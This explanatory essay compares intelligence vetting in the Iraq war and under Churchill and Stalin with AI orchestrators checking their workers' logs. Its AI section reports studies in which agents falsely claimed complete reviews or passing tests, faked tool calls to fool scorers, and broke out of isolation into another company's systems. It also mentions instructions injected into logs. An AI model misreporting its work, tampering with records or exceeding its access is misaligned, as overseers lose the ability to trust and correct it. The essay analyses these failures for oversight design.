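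The analyst on loan had her own reason to distrust the agencies. According to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), she had found a 1998 CIA report mentioning that Osama bin Laden had asked for and received training from an Iraqi service. She urged her DIA colleagues to circulate the reporting behind it. By her account, a senior analyst objected that this "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". If she recorded this accurately, he was filtering information for political reasons, and leaders open skip-level channels partly to get around such filtering. But he also asked how she knew the information was true, as a vetter should.

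In July she wrote a paper called "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case". A senior DIA analyst went through its 26 points in August and disagreed with more than half of them. By then the briefing was already on its way to the top, and its wording on whether Iraq had coordinated with al-Qaeda over the attacks of September 11, 2001, changed with the audience:

| Audience | Date in 2002 | Evidence of coordination |
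|---|---|---|
| Donald Rumsfeld, secretary of defense | August 8 | "one indication" |
| George Tenet, director of central intelligence | August 15 | "one possible indication" |
| Stephen Hadley, deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff | September | "some indications of possible" coordination |

Tenet, whose analysts were best placed to object, got the most cautious wording. His version also lacked a slide about "fundamental problems" in how the agencies assessed information. Feith said the staff left it out because of its critical tone. Hadley and Libby saw an additional slide about an alleged meeting in Prague between Mohammed Atta, the lead hijacker, and an Iraqi intelligence officer.

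The briefing listed the Prague meeting as a "known" contact. The report came from the Czech intelligence service, and American agencies generally agreed that nobody could verify it. The Czechs were confident in their source at the time but lost confidence in him in 2006. Hadley and Libby would have known how little evidence supported the claim if the slide had included a note about the agencies' doubts.

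The slide that Tenet did not see contained a partly reasonable argument that the agencies underestimated how carefully Iraq and al-Qaeda would hide a relationship. A lack of evidence hardly counts against an alliance that both parties can hide well, but it doesn't count in favour of one either, because parties with no alliance would leave just as little evidence. The argument was a reason to remain unsure, but the staff concluded that there was a "mature, symbiotic relationship".

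The agencies had a chance to respond. Tenet called the briefing useful, though he later told investigators that he had only wanted to end the meeting politely. On August 20 his analysts met the Pentagon staff and offered to let them footnote their disagreements in a CIA paper. The staff declined because they thought policy officials should not footnote an intelligence agency's work. Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the staff then briefed Hadley without making the changes discussed at that meeting. Tenet did not know about this September briefing.

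### The charge and the reply

In Seymour Hersh's October 2003 *New Yorker* article "The Stovepipe", Kenneth Pollack accused the Bush administration of dismantling a "filtering process" that had kept bad information from policymakers for fifty years. Reason's *Hershing the Buzz* quotes the passage. Pollack had worked on Iraq at the National Security Council, and his own book had generally supported using force, so opposition to the war does not explain the charge. Hersh saw a more systematic problem and did not accuse the president and his aides of consciously lying, according to a passage quoted in the Sun Journal.

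Feith denied a related story that the Office of Special Plans had passed reports from Iraqi exiles directly to the White House. He also said it was "almost comical" to think that he had set up an alternative to the CIA. The fullest reply came in 2007 from his former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, then run by Eric Edelman. It argued that senior officials have to make decisions on fragmentary evidence and may therefore ask their own staff to question the analysts. It also said that the officials who heard the briefing already had the agencies' reports and could see that it differed from them, and that the staff had marked every version as a draft. The office quoted the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), in which the committee's members agreed unanimously that policymakers'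 probing questions had improved the CIA's work.

This is a good defence of asking questions, but the briefing also drew conclusions. Senator Carl Levin's *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (2007) contrasts Feith's description of the briefing as simply a critique of the CIA's work with the briefing's own title, which presents it as an assessment. Levin had been criticizing Feith's office for years, but the slides support him on this point.

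Gimble, the inspector general, reported in February 2007 that the staff had done nothing illegal or unauthorized. He still called their actions "inappropriate", because they had not clearly shown where their conclusions differed from the agencies' consensus and had in some cases presented their work as intelligence. He found that the underlying intelligence only partly supported their analysis. He told the senators that anyone who presents unvetted, disputed information should present both sides.

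Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* reports that Feith found it "bizarre" to call authorized work inappropriate. The label is awkward for work the deputy secretary had ordered. But Gimble's rule seems sound, and adding one slide might have been enough to follow it.

The Senate Intelligence Committee returned to the subject in June 2008 and compared the administration's public statements with the intelligence. Common Dreams' *Senate Finds Pre-War Bush Claims Exaggerated, False* (2008) quotes the committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, as saying that officials had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". A second report that day, the committee's *Report on Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq* (2008), includes both the evaluation group and the Office of Special Plans in its full title. It covered Pentagon officials'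 meetings in Rome and Paris, not the briefing, so its title probably added to the confusion about which office did what.

### How much stovepiping explains

Later evidence supported the agencies' vetted view of Iraq and al-Qaeda. A 2002 CIA document found "no conclusive signs of cooperation on specific terrorist operations", according to RFE/RL's *Pentagon Says No Evidence Of Al-Qaeda-Hussein Link* (2007). Captured documents and the interrogation of Saddam Hussein later confirmed that his government had not been cooperating directly with al-Qaeda, according to a newspaper report quoted in In These Times' *Declassified DoD Report Confirms No Iraq-Al Qaeda Link Before War*. The British CIG's *Review of Intelligence on Possible Links Between Al Qaida and Saddam's Regime* (2004) also concluded that contacts in the 1990s had not gone beyond the exploratory stage.

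On Iraq's weapons, however, the vetted view was badly wrong. In October 2002 the agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the Senate committee's finding that these judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. The committee blamed a series of failures, particularly in how the analysts worked, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005) adds that the committee thought "groupthink" had kept CIA analysts from considering other possibilities.

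Feith's staff can hardly have caused these errors. The Pentagon said that the evaluation group did not focus on Iraqi weapons, and the Senate committee found that policymakers had not pressed the agencies to change their conclusions on Iraq's links to terrorism. Analysts may lean towards what they know a leader hopes to hear, even if nobody asks them to. But the mistake about weapons was widespread, and Pollack (2004) recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the American public and much of the rest of the world expected the invading forces to find such weapons.

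The agencies' regular channels also carried reports from one of the worst sources of the period. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed his account to the DIA, which circulated it in about a hundred reports. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the DIA had not tried to establish whether he was telling the truth. The CIA believed him, but he turned out to be unreliable. His hundred reports repeat, on a much larger scale, the problem of the four reports that should have raised a claim only to 33 percent. Sending a report through the proper offices does not help if nobody there traces it to its source.

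Stovepiping therefore explains little of the mistake about weapons. It may explain more of what officials claimed about al-Qaeda, but even there its influence is hard to measure. Tenet himself told Congress that there was "solid reporting" of senior contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda going back a decade, and Edelman's office maintained that there was no evidence anyone had relied on the briefing alone. But Levin pointed out that Vice President Dick Cheney had publicly cited a magazine article as the "best source" on the relationship, and that article was based on a leaked document from Feith's office. Officials who already favoured the war might have made similar claims without the briefing, but it gave them a version of the evidence that expressed fewer doubts.

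### Churchill and Stalin

Winston Churchill bypassed some of the vetting of his intelligence. In August 1940 he told his staff that he did not want reports "sifted and digested" by the intelligence authorities. An aide, Desmond Morton, was to pick out the important ones and show him the originals. Churchill also began to receive deciphered German messages from the codebreakers at Bletchley Park.

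Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, describes how this helped in the spring of 1941. After a coup in Yugoslavia in late March, deciphered messages showed that the Germans had ordered armoured divisions from the Balkans to southern Poland and then stopped the move. Churchill concluded that Hitler had been preparing to attack the Soviet Union and that the coup had only delayed him. It took Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee until June to conclude firmly that Hitler intended to attack.

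But in May 1941 Churchill also read a report by the German general Friedrich Paulus that Rommel's troops in North Africa were exhausted and short of supplies, and he pressed the British commander there, Archibald Wavell, to attack. Wavell's offensives in May and June both failed. The report was genuine, but the superiors who sent Paulus to Africa wanted to restrain Rommel, so Paulus had some reason to stress the shortages. Even if the report was accurate, Churchill could not learn from it whether Wavell's tanks were ready.

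Joseph Stalin also read raw reports and trusted his own judgment of them. *Grand Delusion* (Gabriel Gorodetsky, 1999) and *What Stalin Knew* (David Murphy, 2005) describe the many warnings of a German attack that reached him in the first half of 1941. Stalin doubted that Hitler would attack before dealing with Britain, and suspected the British of trying to draw the Soviet Union into the war. Days before the invasion on June 22, a source in the German air ministry reported that preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscene reply and called the man a "disinformer".

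Stalin had good reason to suspect the British, who badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war and might have warned him whether or not an attack was coming. But he also suspected agents in Berlin and Tokyo who had no connection with Churchill. The Pentagon's analysts and the DIA gave too much weight to single sources, whereas Stalin gave too little weight to independent sources because he treated them all as part of one British plot. This was like keeping an estimate at 33 percent when four separate reports justify raising it to 80. The Germans made his task harder by spreading false stories, including one that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before any attack.

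The comparison can't show whether leaders should read raw intelligence. The deciphered messages were the Germans' own, so Churchill seldom had to wonder whether a source had invented them, while Stalin depended more on agents who might be lying. Churchill's generals and intelligence chiefs could also argue with him without fearing for their lives, though Wavell lost his command that summer. Reading raw reports seems much safer for a leader if other people dare to contradict him or her.

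### Keeping raw access and adding vetting

A leader can read an original report with an analyst's comment beside it. The comment should cover how reliable the source has been, whether other reports came from the same person, what else could explain the facts and how confident the analyst is. In a company, an internal auditor could do this for letters from employees. Whoever comments should not be able to change the report or hold it back, a power the American divisions had when Patton's information service reported on them. Under this rule, the 1998 CIA report that mentioned bin Laden's training could have gone to the top along with the senior DIA analyst's doubts about it.

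The Pentagon's inspector general proposed something similar in his draft report. Policy staff who disagreed with the agencies would state the agencies' consensus and explain why they disagreed. Edelman's office objected that policy staff would then have to check every policy paper with the agencies. That would be a heavy burden, but the rule could apply only to papers that draw conclusions about disputed facts, such as whether two men met in Prague.

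Some other safeguards take little effort. Briefers can give every audience the same version, preferably with an analyst in the room. An agency can give each source a permanent number, so that a leader who sees the same number on four reports knows they came from one source without learning who it is. She can also read a random sample of the reports her aides left out. If they withheld 200 reports and 20 of those contradicted what they told her, a random sample of ten would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the 20.

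Analysts need time to comment on a raw report, but a warning of an attack tomorrow must go up at once. An analyst can send it marked as unvetted and add the comment within hours. This should be an exception, because the leader may make up her mind before the comment arrives.

The comment is also useful only if the analyst is free to write it candidly. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a summary of reports on German war plans. In his own assessment at the end, he wrote that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence, which Stalin already believed. Golikov's predecessor had been more candid and had lost the post. Analysts who comment on raw reports therefore need protection from dismissal for unwelcome comments, much as inspectors general do.

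## When an AI orchestrator reads its workers' logs

Some AI systems now divide work much as organizations do. One language model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and gives each part to another model instance, a worker. Suppose a company asks such a system to check 200 supplier contracts for a clause that lets suppliers raise their prices. The orchestrator might give ten contracts to each of 20 workers. Each worker opens files, searches them and reads the results, then writes a short report, such as "I reviewed all ten contracts and found the clause in two." The software around the worker records every step in a log, which can be stored beside the report. The orchestrator usually gets only the 20 reports, which it combines into an answer for the company.

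An orchestrator that reads a worker's log bypasses the worker's summary, which condenses the work as a middle manager would and can omit the same information. This is not strictly a skip-level channel, because the worker reports directly to the orchestrator. To the company, however, the orchestrator is itself a middle manager, so an employee who reads a worker's log is using a true skip-level channel.

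### How far reports depart from logs

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately AI agents describe their own work. An agent is a model that does a task on its own, using tools such as file search. They gave twelve models five jobs that each involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no model had to skip any for lack of room. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs.

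A program then searched each log for text from every file and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of the runs.

For the incomplete runs, another model compared what the agent had written with the list of unread files. In 53 percent of them the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28 percent it did not mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading. The misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

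The false claims often hid missed faults. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 percent, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the remaining files.

These rates probably don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

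*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines what reports leave out in ordinary work, using 5,851 recorded sessions of software developers working with coding agents. In the 5,115 sessions where a final report could be matched to a log, the report referred on average to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A model given only the report reconstructed about a fifth of the actions.

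Much of this omission is harmless, since few developers want to hear about 59 separate actions. More worryingly, the researchers also found that the further agents departed from their stated plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. When agents followed the plan, their reports tended to match what they did. The comparison is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types, such as reading and writing. But if it is right, a reader who liked the plan may find the report most reassuring when the agent did something else.

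Reports can also be wrong about what they do mention. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with their logs and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. Yang, He and colleagues took their reports from the same collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. They also say that the 37 percent describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection.

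Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer objected. In about 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version.

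In one of their cases, a finding lost its uncertainty between two levels. An agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that part of an audio system might not be receiving sound. The final report to the developer stated as fact that this part carried no sound.

### Reports to people and reports to orchestrators

All of these figures come from reports that agents wrote for people. Workers might report more accurately to an orchestrator, perhaps because it asks narrower questions. They might also report less accurately, and false claims might last longer, because no developer comes back to say the program still doesn't work. Yang and colleagues leave the question of how agents report to orchestrators for future research.

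A second experiment by Smyth and colleagues comes closer. In 1,200 further runs, they told six models either to delegate substantial parts of the review to workers or to do everything themselves. Delegation helped the models cover more files. But when reviews were still incomplete, the models hid the gap in their final reports 83 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

For the Claude models, this share was higher with delegation than without it. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been harder.

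The experiment also measured only what the user received. It cannot show whether a worker misled the orchestrator or whether the orchestrator made up the claim itself. The first can happen with at least one of these models. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (Subagent is another word for worker.)

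### What an orchestrator can learn from a log

None of the research cited here tests whether an orchestrator does better with its workers' logs than with only their reports. That would be the most useful experiment, and without it the case for reading logs depends on less direct evidence.

The nearest comparison is an agent handing its work to a successor. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent whose context window is filling up can start a new agent to continue the task. The new agent gets a summary, a list of next steps and access to the complete history, which it can search without reading it all. They tested the system on a simulated college semester of 1,284 tasks. Of the graded tasks, 207 required the agent to recall something from more than 50 tasks earlier.

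A small OpenAI model scored 70 percent on those 207 tasks with access to the history, and 32 percent without it but still able to start new agents. However, the successor used the history to recall facts and did not have to check whether its predecessor had reported honestly. Nobody writing a summary can foresee every detail that will matter later, and that problem probably affects orchestrators too.

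The best evidence on checking claims comes from Yang and colleagues. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a set of reports with their logs and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60 percent of them. Their guided version, which split each report into separate claims and checked each one for common kinds of error, caught 87 percent. For every 100 unfaithful claims, the unguided version raised about 16 false alarms and the guided version about nine.

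One agent, for example, reported that a list had "infinite scroll", though its own code made users press a button to load more. The guided version detected the false claim, but the plain version did not. Yang and colleagues built the guided version and also labeled the unfaithful claims, and they warn that the detector and the labels may share errors. Even so, someone who reads only a confident and consistent report would have little chance of catching such a claim.

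A simple text search of the logs can sometimes find what matters without a model's judgment. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialized workers. In 25 of these runs, no agent had written the final answer. A content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software had printed an answer anyway. The people who first labelled these 25 failures had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of them, usually the web-browsing worker.

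### Whether the orchestrator acts on what it finds

Wang and colleagues also had a model read 95 failed runs from six systems in full and trace each failure to its source. In 68 of them (72 percent), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. The figure was 90 percent for the 29 Magentic-One runs they examined.

Agents acted on the contradicting evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not act on it. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

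Giving an orchestrator more to read may not be enough to improve it, because in most of these runs some agent already had the evidence it needed. An orchestrator may have to look for contradictions deliberately, as Yang's guided version did, instead of waiting to notice them.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the 95 runs. Agents usually responded by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that it was repeating itself and changed its next step, but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the repetition. Similarly, executives who visited hospital wards found many problems but did not achieve the general improvement they hoped for.

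The result looks worse than it probably is, because the sample included only failed runs. Runs in which an orchestrator caught an error and corrected it properly would often have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often detection leads to a successful correction, but evidence against the error was available in many of the failed runs.

Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues have not yet had people repeat the model's full analysis of the runs, though the model placed the start of the error within one step of the step people had marked as decisive in 59 percent of 88 runs. The runs also come from collections that other researchers released in 2025 and used models much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer orchestrator may use evidence that an older one ignored. But the recent models that Smyth and colleagues tested often misreported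 which files they had read, even though their own records showed which files those were.

In ten of the 95 runs, an agent acting as orchestrator caused the failure by giving its group a garbled or different version of the task. Downs thought that orders degrade on the way down a hierarchy, and here one careless handover was enough to distort them. A worker's log may then show a job done well, so a reader would have to compare the worker's instructions with the user's original request to find the error.

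An agent can also review its own log before it reports. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal activity of three small models to estimate the risk that an agent would falsely report a task as complete. When the risk was high, the software prompted the agent to review its history and check whether the evidence supported its claims. This reduced false reports of completion by about 41 percent on average. The researchers had built failures into many of the tasks, for example by making a file unavailable, so the benefit in ordinary work could be quite different.

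### The cost of reading everything

Suppose each of the 20 workers in the supplier contracts example leaves a log of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Together, the logs come to 2 million tokens. The orchestrator may not be able to take in that much at once, and reading it could cost as much as redoing the work.

It could instead read a few logs chosen at random. Suppose that four of the 20 reports are false. If the orchestrator reads three logs, the chance that none of them belongs to a false report is

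16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 ≈ 0.49

so it has a 51 percent chance of reading at least one of the four. But it must also recognize the problem. If it notices each false report only 60 percent of the time, roughly the rate at which the plain version in Yang's test caught unfaithful claims, its chance of catching any falls to 33 percent.

| Logs read | Tokens | Chance of reading at least one of the four | Chance of catching at least one, at 60% each |
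|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300,000 | 51% | 33% |
| 5 | 500,000 | 72% | 49% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 96% | 77% |
| 20 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 97% |

If seven reports were false, close to the share Yang and colleagues found in their sample, three logs would include at least one of them 75 percent of the time. Random sampling is therefore fairly good at showing that a group of workers is unreliable, but poor at finding every false report. With four false reports, a sample of three includes only 0.6 of them on average. An orchestrator that finds a false report should read more logs before it trusts the other reports.

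A long log can also be harder to interpret correctly. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* that a model given a whole log may focus on irrelevant steps, while a model given only the last part may miss the cause. For example, a program might crash at step 50 because an agent chose a wrong value at step 5. Their system works backward from the visible error and keeps only the steps that could have influenced it. They used these extracts to rewrite agents' instructions, which raised the success rate on a difficult set of software verification tasks from 42.5 to 58.5 percent. This result compares their whole method with the original agents, so it does not show how much the shorter logs contributed.

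Models also misread logs, often in the agent's favour. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to check agents' claims against their logs. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support for 67 percent and a person found support for 36 percent. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person rejected. In one of these, an agent had written "All tests pass" when the log showed that it had searched through the test files but never run the tests. They chose the sample to cover the model's different verdicts, so it doesn't show how many claims are true in general. But an orchestrator that checked logs this generously would approve many reports that it should send back.

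People may not do much better. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface meant to help people find errors in agents' work raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

A log can also contain instructions to its reader that came from web pages or files, so an orchestrator should treat everything in the log as data, as Wang and colleagues told their annotating model to do.

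An orchestrator can deal with long logs by having other workers read them. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns of failure across large collections of logs. Its orchestrator reads very little, to keep its context window free for coordination. Some workers read a sample of logs and suggest patterns, and others test each suggestion against the whole collection. A model compared the system's reports with rival reports. The system's reports won 30 percent of comparisons when the orchestrator worked alone, 66 percent when it had general-purpose workers, and 76 percent when the workers had specialized roles.

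The system diagnosed failures rather than checking other workers' reports, so the benefit may not carry over to that task. An orchestrator that delegates the reading of logs still depends on reports from whoever reads them. Inspectors general have the same problem because they need a hierarchy to handle the information they receive.

### Reports with pointers into the log

If each claim in a report points to the part of the log that supports it, the orchestrator can check the claim without reading the rest of the log. Suppose each of the 20 workers makes five claims about its contracts, and each claim points to a 500-token passage. The orchestrator can then check all 100 claims by reading 50,000 tokens, a fortieth of the full logs and a sixth of the sample of three.

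Manglik and colleagues' system does something similar. Each finding in its reports cites the logs that support it and gives the share of logs in which the pattern appears, so a program can check both against the collection. The researchers gave the logs short labels because models tend to make mistakes when they copy long strings of random characters, and a single wrong digit makes a citation useless.

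*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered version. One agent studies the logs of each task and writes a report on why the attempts succeeded or failed, and the system combines the reports into an overview. A second agent starts with the overview and can check a claim by opening the individual reports and then the original logs. It uses what it learns to improve the instructions and tools of a coding agent. After ten rounds, the coding agent's success rate on a set of programming tasks had risen from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. The gain came from the whole process, so we can't tell how much access to the logs contributed.

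The wording of a claim also affects how easily the orchestrator can check it. In one of Yang's cases, an agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test it ran and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". An orchestrator could require every worker to list what it has not checked, then use those lists to decide where to send the next worker.

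The worker chooses its own pointers, so they may lead to the most flattering passage. Even an accurate pointer may not support the worker's claim. In another of Yang's cases, an agent filtered a code-checking tool's output to show only a line saying that the tool had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean." A pointer to that line would have been accurate, but the line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

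Pointers also cannot show what a worker left out. A worker that read eight of its ten contracts can give a perfect pointer for each of the eight. The method Smyth and colleagues used to measure unread files would help, because a program can search every log for text from each assigned contract and list the contracts that never appear. This needs no sampling and very little of the orchestrator's attention, but it would count a whole contract as read even if the worker had seen only one line.

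A sensible orchestrator might therefore run such a program on all 20 logs, follow the pointers for the claims that matter most, and read a few randomly chosen logs in full to find problems that the other two steps would miss. Each step makes up for a weakness in another, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A worker model doesn't hope for promotion or fear dismissal over a bad report. Friebel and Raith think open channels can distort hiring when managers could lose their jobs to able subordinates, but an orchestrator has no job to lose, so a log that exposes weak work should not have this effect. The worker also needs no anonymity, because the orchestrator cannot retaliate against it as a manager might against an employee.

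Its reports can still be too favourable, for a different reason. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for seeming to have completed a task. If the people or programs that score an agent's work see only its summary, they may score a report that discloses unread files lower than one that claims to have covered everything. The agent would then learn to claim full coverage, without anything like fear or ambition. The study did not test this explanation.

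If the explanation is correct, the remedy also differs. A leader tries to make employees feel safe enough to speak, whereas a developer would have to change what training rewards. OpenAI tried this with an earlier model that had made false claims about its own actions, giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete runs. The figure might have been higher without this training, but the training did not solve the problem.

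The other large difference is that the software can keep the complete log. A nurse's morning on a hospital ward is recorded only in notes and memories, and each person who passes on her account may leave some of it out. The orchestrator, the company and an outside auditor can all read identical copies of an AI worker's log without interrupting the work. The orchestrator can also return to the log a week later with a question nobody had thought of at the time.

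This advantage depends on keeping the log out of the worker's control. In 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a better score on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that agents expecting the scorer to inspect their records had tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Workers at a site may similarly clean up before the chief executive visits. Lin and colleagues guard against such tampering by giving the agent that makes changes read-only access to the records and the scoring software.

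Workers in an AI system are usually more alike than the members of a human team. If all 20 workers run the same model, they may misread an unusual contract in the same way. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, just as four intelligence reports from one source should count only once. The orchestrator may run that model too, and could repeat the mistake when it reads the log. For important claims, it seems safer to have a different model or a person check the log against the original contract.
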